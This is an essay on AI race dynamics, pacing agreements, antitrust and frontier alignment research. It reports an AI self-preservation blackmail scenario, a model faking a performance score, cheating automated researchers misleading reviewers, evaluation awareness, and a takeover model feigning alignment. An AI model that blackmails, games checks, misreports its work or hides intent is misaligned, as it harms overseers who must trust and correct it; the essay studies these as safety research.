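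Even a slight slowdown may be valuable. If safety research removed 8% of the remaining danger each year, reaching the critical moment a year earlier would raise a 20% risk to about 21.7%. A company could then speed up the field by about a year before it cancelled the 1.75-point benefit. But Amodei puts a much higher value on time when he argues for slowing down, writing that an extra year or two spent advancing alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If that means halving the risk over eighteen months, just over two months of acceleration would cancel the whole benefit. One of the two leading developers has quite plausibly sped up the field by more than that.

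Amodei's partial answer is that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. On that view, speeding up the field did little harm in its early years but does a lot now, so founding Anthropic might have lowered the risk even if developing more capable frontier models in 2026 raises it.

A company can also take part without trying to lead. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to push so hard for first place. A company that deliberately stays a little behind has a smaller s but also a smaller a. Suppose leading means a = 3, with the other numbers as before, and following means a = 0.5, s = 0.05 and n = 0.4. Leading adds 1.25 points of risk, while following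 changes it by 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 points, a small reduction. These figures are also invented, but they show that a reason to take part isn't automatically a reason to lead.

### Rivals with the same argument

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned roughly that a careful company should build AI because others will anyway, and Musk's reasoning was partly the same. Critics sometimes say that every new entrant has justified itself this way, but some developers don't seem to believe AI is dangerous and so don't need this justification.

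The repetition is suspicious mainly because each founder is judging their own carefulness. Suppose three companies are equally safe, but each believes it is five points safer than the others. With a at 1 point, each calculates that it lowers the risk by 0.75 points. Because the gap is actually zero, each instead adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, and together they raise the risk by 1.5 points. One of the actual founders could still be right. But founders evidently find the argument convincing whether or not it is true of them, so outsiders shouldn't take their word for the size of the gap.

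A new entrant also intensifies the competition that it cites as its reason for entering. Google might have built powerful AI without OpenAI or Anthropic, but its speed depends partly on its competitors. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to "race to the top", which pushes others into both races. He doesn't think this is worthwhile, because he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. Amodei insists that he doesn't mean a rush, but this is a weak reply because competitors respond to a company's model releases as well as its safety papers.

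This objection gives a reason to think a is large, but it doesn't show that a exceeds the benefits. It also counts more against founding a company than against keeping one going, because if Anthropic closed, its rivals would keep most of the investment and attention that its success has brought to the industry.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people worried about AI see the competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, but all of them would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced. In their view, a company that races is part of the problem and can't excuse itself by pointing to the others, just as someone who drops litter can't excuse it by pointing to the litter already on the ground.

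Karnofsky accepts this morality for littering but denies that AI is a similar case. He told Wiblin that too many of the people developing AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may be happy to accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. Rivals like that prefer a race to a joint slowdown, so a careful company can't get them to slow down by offering to do the same. Karnofsky compares the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which isn't defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks such rivals would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to recruit people who want to win.

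Karnofsky also answers a subtler version of the argument. Some decision theorists hold that a person should ask what would happen if everyone who thinks as they do made the same choice, even if their own choice wouldn't cause the others'. He replies that his decision to leave would correlate very little with the decisions of people who aren't worried. If everyone who is worried left, the result would be the slight slowing he described. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but expects such an exodus to be bad overall.

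His account of the rivals fit 2025 better than it fits late 2026, at least judging by their public statements. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support soon after Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Their conduct is more ambiguous. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that would gladly slow down if everyone else did might keep releasing models while it waited, and so might a company with no intention of slowing down.

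If the leaders do mean what they say, they are playing what game theorists call an assurance game. They would each slow down if they were sure the others would too, and they race only because they fear being left behind. Promises they can check may be enough to stop such a race. Only compulsion would work against the rivals Karnofsky describes. He wants compulsion in any case, because he sees no way to get the risk really low without government policy that makes everyone follow the same rules.

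### When a careful company would stop

Anyone who defends taking part should be able to say when it would cease to be right. Wiblin put this to Karnofsky, asking at what level of capability Anthropic would halt and call on others to do the same. Speaking only for himself, and without trying to match the company's written policy, Karnofsky said that capability was the wrong test. He distinguished three situations:

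- If there is a strong enough case that a model isn't trying to take over the world and will do more good than harm, there is no good reason to pause, however capable it is.
- If a model could do unlimited harm and shows concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no further part in building it and would turn to safety research.
- If a model might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody is sure, the decision depends on what a pause would accomplish.

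In the uncertain case, he would consult his policy team and people with contacts at other companies. Announcing that the company was stopping because its AI was unsafe might persuade governments to regulate or rivals to stop, or they might dismiss the warning as doomerism and carry on. He calls this an inherently difficult political judgement and declines to set a threshold in advance.

But a developer should expect uncertainty. Karnofsky says in the same interview that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing suspicious, and to be as helpful and honest as possible until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Such a model would never show the concrete signs that he would treat as decisive. The company would then have to base its choice on a forecast of how politicians and competitors would react, and with a great deal of money at stake, it could nearly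 always find a reason to wait.

Amodei says in a parenthesis that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor why he would find out if it were false.

### Slowing down if others do

A company can also take a position between racing and stopping alone, in which it will slow down if its competitors do. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of frontier developers, calls for making this possible (the text is reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories say that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those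 tools.

The letter had 1,224 signatures the day after its publication, when Mowshowitz wrote about it. An early count found 546 at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of the staff LinkedIn listed for each. Most employees didn't sign, but an unusual number of senior people did, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Musk's company was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so Anthropic, where Karnofsky works, has now backed a description of the race quite close to the one he rejected a year earlier.

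The signatories disagree about what they would do with the tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world is in a deadly race that nobody will quit unilaterally, and that it must coordinate to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll can imagine urgently wanting an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed a stop and promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares complains that the letter uses ambiguous language to play down the danger. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous, but thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

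Amodei's position on slowing down moved quickly during 2026. In June he proposed compulsory testing modelled on aviation, with government power to block unsafe releases, and advised against getting ahead of the evidence with anything stronger. By September, the growing use of AI to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that developers must slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

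1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, and to verify that everyone complies.

The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the second step in more detail. The limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints. For instance, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer developed it further.

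In November Amodei asked Congress to impose much of this by law. One of his proposals would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Another would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he proposes no values for those thresholds.

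None of this is a promise to stop if everyone else does. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. A pause that included China would remove only the first of these reasons. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that covered everyone, and presumes that he wouldn't. Anthropic's offer falls far short of the coordinated stop that its more radical critics want.

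Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, also thinks the offer is self-serving. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his fears, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise any of them when they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators who worked inside Anthropic for a fifth of what the employees around them earned would end up applying for jobs there. He expects their relationship with Anthropic to resemble Arthur Andersen's with Enron, the energy company whose books it audited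 before both collapsed.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that companies should set standards voluntarily while laws were pending. But *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an attack on him in The American Conservative, shows that he also called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method. His proposals would also do more than turn Anthropic's practices into law. The company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on its successors, and he is asking for a wait at least four times as long. Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators is stronger, because Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as one of them for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative.

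### Antitrust and verification

US antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements, including price-fixing and those whose only point is to restrict output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court put a pacing agreement in the first category, a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable, but that would not be a slowdown.

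Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, their complaint relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman then said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present these statements as proof that the companies knew what they were doing. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. An executive who announces that his company will slow down if its rivals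 do may therefore be giving plaintiffs evidence against it.

Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also feared that a waiver would entrench the largest developers (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

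Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies could sign much the same agreement to protect their profits as to prevent a catastrophe. Developers also may not need an exemption for much of what they want to do. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A statute that bound every developer would largely avoid the difficulty, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. Antitrust law also doesn't stop any company from slowing down by itself.

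Verification is harder because outsiders can't easily see what a developer is training or how its staff use unreleased models. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that secretly kept going through a three-month slowdown might therefore overtake those that complied. Embedded evaluators are supposed to catch this, but Mowshowitz finds that developers have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

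China would be even harder to monitor. The two governments most needed for a treaty also reacted badly to the September essay. According to Alberto, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China while it negotiates. That may be sensible if the talks fail, but it also makes the Chinese accusation easier to believe.

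### What companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

On 29 September, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreement requires anyone to slow down.

The companies asked for more on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, sums up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's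 council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's new plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't.

Congress may be more receptive from January. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party's leaders had not even decided whether to create a special committee on AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which goes much further than Amodei's proposals, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

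Anthropic has postponed training its next model for at least six weeks without waiting for anyone to match it, which goes slightly beyond a conditional promise. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in such a close race. It is about half as long as the waiting period he wants Congress to impose on everyone.

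## What safety research gains from working on frontier models

Postponing a training run lowers the risk only if somebody learns something useful in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%. If alignment researchers remove 2% of the remaining risk each year, a five-year stop lowers it to 18.1%. If they remove 8% a year, the same stop lowers it to 13.2%, a reduction more than three times as large. Anyone who wants a coordinated stop therefore has reason to want productive alignment research both before and during it. Researchers at frontier developers say they can do this work properly only on the most capable models.

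Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the argument early, and gave four reasons:

- Many of the most serious failures might appear only in models close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue with each other to help a person judge who is right.
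- Researchers are mostly worried about future models, so they need to see how a method's results change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

According to a footnote, ordinary customer access isn't enough. Customers can send a model text and read its answers, but they can't examine its internal computations or freely retrain it.

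The first reason is hard to dispute. A model may behave well merely because it recognises a test, and nobody could have studied that problem on much weaker models, which can't recognise one. The last reason deserves more attention than it gets. If alignment proves intractable, a record of failed attempts on real systems would be the strongest argument for halting development, and Anthropic said its job would then be to sound the alarm. The company also acknowledged that safety research might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems, partly by making models more capable. It weighed this risk against the prospect that careful researchers would only ever study systems far behind the frontier.

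The argument has changed since 2023. The early version mentioned only in passing that models might help with alignment research, but the current plan that Marks describes depends on that help. Amodei now treats the chance to learn from today's models as a reason to slow down.

Even if safety researchers need the most capable models that exist, that doesn't give anyone a reason to build more capable ones. If every developer stopped tomorrow, today's models would be the frontier, and alignment teams could go on studying them for years. To justify the next training run on research grounds, a company would have to show either that its researchers have learned most of what they can from current models or that the most important failures haven't appeared yet. It could make the second claim about every model until one caused a catastrophe.

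### What a model doesn't write down

One of the better results from in-house research concerns reasoning that a model doesn't write out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a way to list the words that a model's internal state disposes it to say, whether or not it says them.

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer ℓ it holds a long list of numbers, h_ℓ, for every token, and the list at the final layer determines which token comes next. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to h_ℓ at one token t would alter the final list at that token and every later one, t′. They average the effect over a thousand passages:

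J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

The tool, which the researchers call the Jacobian lens, multiplies h_ℓ by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual step for turning its final list of numbers into words. This gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The averaging separates what the state generally disposes the model to say from what is specific to one passage.

The researchers tested the method on a well-known scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the top-ranked words included "leverage" when it read about the affair and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" had also been among the top-ranked words when it read the early part of the prompt. Across six versions of the scenario with 30 runs each,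 Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail.

The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns for a list of words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model now wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. But some of it evidently did, which the original score of zero didn't show.

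A more mundane explanation is that suppressing the word "fake" also makes a model less likely to write that a scenario is fake, and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. The original runs give some evidence that this doesn't fully explain the result. In about 52 of them, the model never mentioned a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the 7% rate, about four of those runs should have contained it, but none did.

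Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score instead. "Manipulation" ranked highly in the lens's output as the model typed the false numbers. An auditor could see the edit without any special tool, but the lens gave some evidence that it wasn't an innocent mistake.

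A more demanding check used models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, including one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent at the start of the cheating model's replies and essentially absent from a normal model's. Safety training weakened this signal without removing it, which matched the model's behaviour. It seemed well behaved in conversation but still misbehaved on some coding tasks.

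The same team tried to make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, more honest. They interrupted it partway through ten thousand tasks, asked it questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained it to give thoughtful answers based on Anthropic's written principles. They never trained it on the tasks themselves. They then tested it without asking it to reflect, and had another model grade its dishonesty from 0 to 1.

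In 27 long transcripts where an agent failed to find a software bug and made one up, the average score for the model's progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, it fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Suppressing 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the first score back to 0.22, so most of that improvement seems to have depended on those concepts. On the role-plays, suppression undid only part of the gain. These effects are large for training that did not include the tested behaviour, though both tests cover quite narrow kinds of lying.

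Outsiders could have invented the method, but they couldn't have done this research on Claude, because calculating J_ℓ requires the model's weights (its internal parameters), which Anthropic keeps secret. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced public code and a demonstration on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were also no longer at the frontier when the paper appeared in July 2026. Researchers were still learning important things from models that Anthropic had already surpassed, which weakens the claim that they need ever more capable ones.

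### Models as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner directly tested the plan to have models align their successors. They set copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The copies read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model and shared their results. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

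The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third scored zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

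The best methods improved results on all ten problems, including on a benchmark that the automated researchers never saw. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On sycophancy, however, the complete version of the system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap in the runs that tested which of its parts mattered.

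For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on other abilities. The automated methods' lead is less impressive than it sounds, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

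The difference in cost may matter more than which group did better. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from didn't help them, at least on these problems. If this result holds up, this kind of work will mainly need people to decide what to measure.

A monitor caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. In a few cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about what a method did. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their systems weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

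In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method used around 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 did a respectable job of training a stronger model, although its result is inflated because it was optimising for that same audit, and an audit of ten known problems provides little evidence about unknown ones.

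### What outside researchers can do

Only that last experiment needed a developer's access, because nobody outside Anthropic has an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. A university could have done the rest with the public code, rented processors and a paid Claude account. But the university would still have relied on Opus 4.8 as the researcher, so the work depended on a frontier developer having built that model.

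The kind of access determines which experiments are possible:

| Access | Work it allows |
|---|---|
| Paid use of a closed model | Testing its behaviour; using it as a research assistant |
| Open weights | Examining its internal computations; retraining it; planting faults to see whether a method finds them |
| A closed model's weights, by agreement with the developer | The same work on the models that people actually use |
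| Unfinished models and training records | Audits before release; finding out which stage of training caused a failure |

Open models have made the footnote in Anthropic's 2023 argument look dated. Anthropic wrote there that researchers had to develop AI systems internally to study how they work and how training changes them. Chen and colleagues also ran their automated researchers for a week on an open model with 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten problems together. Planting faults doesn't require a frontier model either, and Anthropic itself proposed doing it with small models that couldn't cause much harm.

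Outsiders mainly lack what is listed in the last two rows of the table, and the obstacles are commercial and legal. Developers have good reasons to protect their weights from theft, but they already trust thousands of employees and could trust some vetted outsiders. The scientific case for studying frontier models therefore supports giving good researchers access, whoever employs them, more strongly than it supports having in-house teams.

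### Why alignment research may fall behind

Alignment research is easiest when experiments are quick and the problems are familiar. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when models work on tasks lasting days, and each attempted fix may then need many long runs to test. Five automated researchers can run 150 half-hour trials in 15 hours of training time, but if each trial took three days, they would need 90 days. More processors would only partly solve this, because the researchers use earlier results to choose each experiment. Developers can often measure capabilities faster, for instance by checking whether a program passes its tests, so alignment could improve steadily and still fall further behind capabilities.

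Failures that nobody has seen before are harder for an automated researcher to work on, since it has no benchmark to measure its progress. Some may have been too minor in weaker models to attract attention. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system on the record of previous generations of models to predict which failures the next one will have. This is sensible, but it would work best for failures that resemble old ones.

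The measurements may also become less reliable as models improve. Earlier Claude models sometimes attempted blackmail in the email scenario and Sonnet 4.5 did not, but that result changed when researchers suppressed the model's recognition of the test, so it is not clear evidence of progress. Concerns about monitoring GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's warning to investors about its own measurements also suggest that reliability may decline. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the easiest ways to catch misbehaviour, so losing it would be a setback even if tools like the Jacobian lens could partly replace it. This evidence does not prove that alignment research is losing ground overall, but it does make rising test scores a poor sign that it is keeping up.

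### Whether small steps add up

On the incremental view, alignment can succeed without a plan for superintelligence, because researchers need only align the next model well enough to trust it with much of the work on the one after. Each step is small. For example, when Sonnet 5 trained the early Opus 4.8, the two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

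*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that using AI models to do alignment research could fail. A misaligned model might sabotage the research, or people and models might look for a solution together and know that they had failed to find one. The paper concentrates on a less obvious danger, that the research looks convincing but contains serious errors nobody notices. This could happen even if no model sabotaged the work. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks with no clear standard of success, such as judging whether a set of experiments justifies trusting a model. Human reviewers find this work hard to check, and models may miss the same mistakes that people do.

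Chen and colleagues cite this argument, and partly because of it they chose problems where benchmarks rather than human judgement decided which methods worked. Their success is good evidence that models can already do the measurable part of alignment research, but much weaker evidence about the part that is hard to measure, which includes deciding whether a superhuman model is safe to run.

Errors can also accumulate. Suppose there are ten generations of models and each handover has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error that nobody notices at the time. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A defender of the incremental view can reasonably answer that most errors won't be fatal, because the model will visibly misbehave and its developer will fix it. If developers catch four in five errors this way, the risk per handover falls to 1% and the total risk to about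 10%.

This answer fails for the first model that can overpower its overseers. If the tenth handover produces that model, no one can correct the error afterwards, so the full 5% applies. The total is then 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.95, or about 13%, and the last step accounts for more than a third of it. These numbers are invented, but the last step would account for a disproportionate share under any numbers that assume developers normally learn from their mistakes.

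Pessimists can go further and argue that nine successes are weak evidence about the tenth attempt. The first nine models had no realistic chance of taking over, and a model that aimed to take over and understood its situation would have behaved well until it had one. Anthropic conceded something close to this in 2023, when it wrote that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It also compared the overseers of such a system to novices trying to spot a chess grandmaster's bad moves. The email experiment is a mild example of the problem, since the same model behaved differently when it no longer recognized the test.

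One reply is that methods do carry over to larger models, as they did in Chen and colleagues' tests, but those tests only went from very small models to slightly larger ones, none of which could overpower people. A stronger reply is that researchers needn't rely on behaviour alone. They can plant misalignment in a model and check whether their tools find it, as the Jacobian lens did. The sceptic will answer that the researchers knew what they had planted, and that those models weren't capable enough to pose the real problem. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens reveals all misaligned reasoning, and think it might miss misbehaviour that a model has practised enough.

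A better reply from the incremental side is that every route to superintelligence includes a first attempt. If governments banned superintelligence for fifty years and then allowed it, somebody would still have to run the first model capable of overpowering people. They would surely prefer to have fifty years of tested methods to draw on. Only a permanent ban would avoid the problem. The lack of a second attempt is therefore a poor reason to give up incremental research.

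It is a much better reason not to treat incremental success as permission to continue. With more time, researchers might develop a theory that predicts how a model will behave before anyone runs it, instead of extrapolating from weaker models. In a race, a series of encouraging results is more likely to persuade executives that the next step is safe. The undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe would do the most damage in that situation, because the developer would proceed with unwarranted confidence.

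In 2023, Anthropic said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It expected that if its methods seemed to work, its models would pass even very hard tests, and said this could mean either that alignment was easy or that the models were pretending to be aligned. It hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, could distinguish the two, and called this a "big, risky bet". By July 2026, this approach had partly succeeded. Researchers could read some of what a model left unsaid, but mostly one word at a time, and they could not make sense of some of the readings.

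## How alignment research can speed up or enable development

Alignment research can work as intended and still bring a catastrophe closer, because research that makes a model easier to direct may also make it more capable, more saleable or quicker to build. The extent to which it does so is its capability spillover. Three routes lead from alignment research to faster or more dangerous development:

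- It makes models more useful, so more people pay for them and investors fund larger ones.
- It removes an obstacle to release, by fixing a fault that would have made a company hesitate.
- It prevents small accidents, which lets developers reach more dangerous levels of capability before anything fails.

A piece of research may affect development through only one of these routes. For example, training a coding agent not to delete files at random doesn't make it better at programming, but a company might be unwilling to sell the agent without that training.

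### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The best-known case of alignment research making models more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This is the post-training method that rewards a model for responses people are likely to prefer. Engineers adjust the model π to maximise

E[r(y)] − β E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))],

where y is a response that π writes, r is the score learned from people's comparisons, and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. The second term measures how far π has drifted from π₀, and the number β sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty, the model would tend to find strange responses that fool r.

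Paul Christiano and others developed the method at OpenAI from 2017, partly as groundwork for supervising models whose work people can't easily check. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a language model that had mostly just continued whatever text people gave it, and named the result InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much better at doing what people asked, though it didn't know more than GPT-3, and to a company selling a product that improvement can be worth more than extra knowledge. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022.

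Christiano (2023) answered critics of this research in a post on the forum LessWrong less than two months later. He argued that researchers had to get a simple method running before they could learn how it fails, and that more ambitious schemes such as debate also need a score based on scarce human judgements. He thought the commercial effect was modest, because developers could have made a nearly equivalent product by training a model on examples of good answers, and somebody would soon have tried human feedback anyway. He also thought that withholding it might have caused problems later, because the public would have taken longer to find out how capable the models already were, and progress would then have been more sudden.

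One critic replied that human feedback was practically the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use its chat format and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

The critic and Christiano disagreed less once they compared the $10 billion with total AI investment. The critic put that total at between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was happy to accept that. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic thought the $10 billion did perhaps three to five times as much to hasten general AI as other AI investment, and that ChatGPT might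 have made the race itself much worse.

Neither of them had an experiment that isolated the effect of human feedback. The critic pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which soon became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without human feedback, and the critic considered it too badly behaved to be a viable product. But Microsoft had released it, which suggests that even if the guess was right, companies without RLHF would still have shipped chatbots, though worse and probably less profitable ones.

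Company leaders sometimes deny that safety and capabilities conflict. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a false dichotomy to discuss them separately, because progress on the two often goes together. Human feedback is an example, since the same training made GPT-3 both more obedient and more useful. Critics of the method object to that combination. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper similarly complains that it is convenient for the leading companies to present catastrophic risk mainly as a problem of technical alignment, when the goals of alignment also have commercial value.

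A better defence is that the products would have shipped anyway, but this reduces the benefits of the research as well as its harms. If other people would have developed human feedback a year later, Christiano and his colleagues allowed work on the harder safety problems to start at most a year earlier. Another commenter argued that the work was either inevitable, and so made no difference, or avoidable, and so did harm. Christiano correctly answered that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that one has to weigh a harmful side effect against the benefits.

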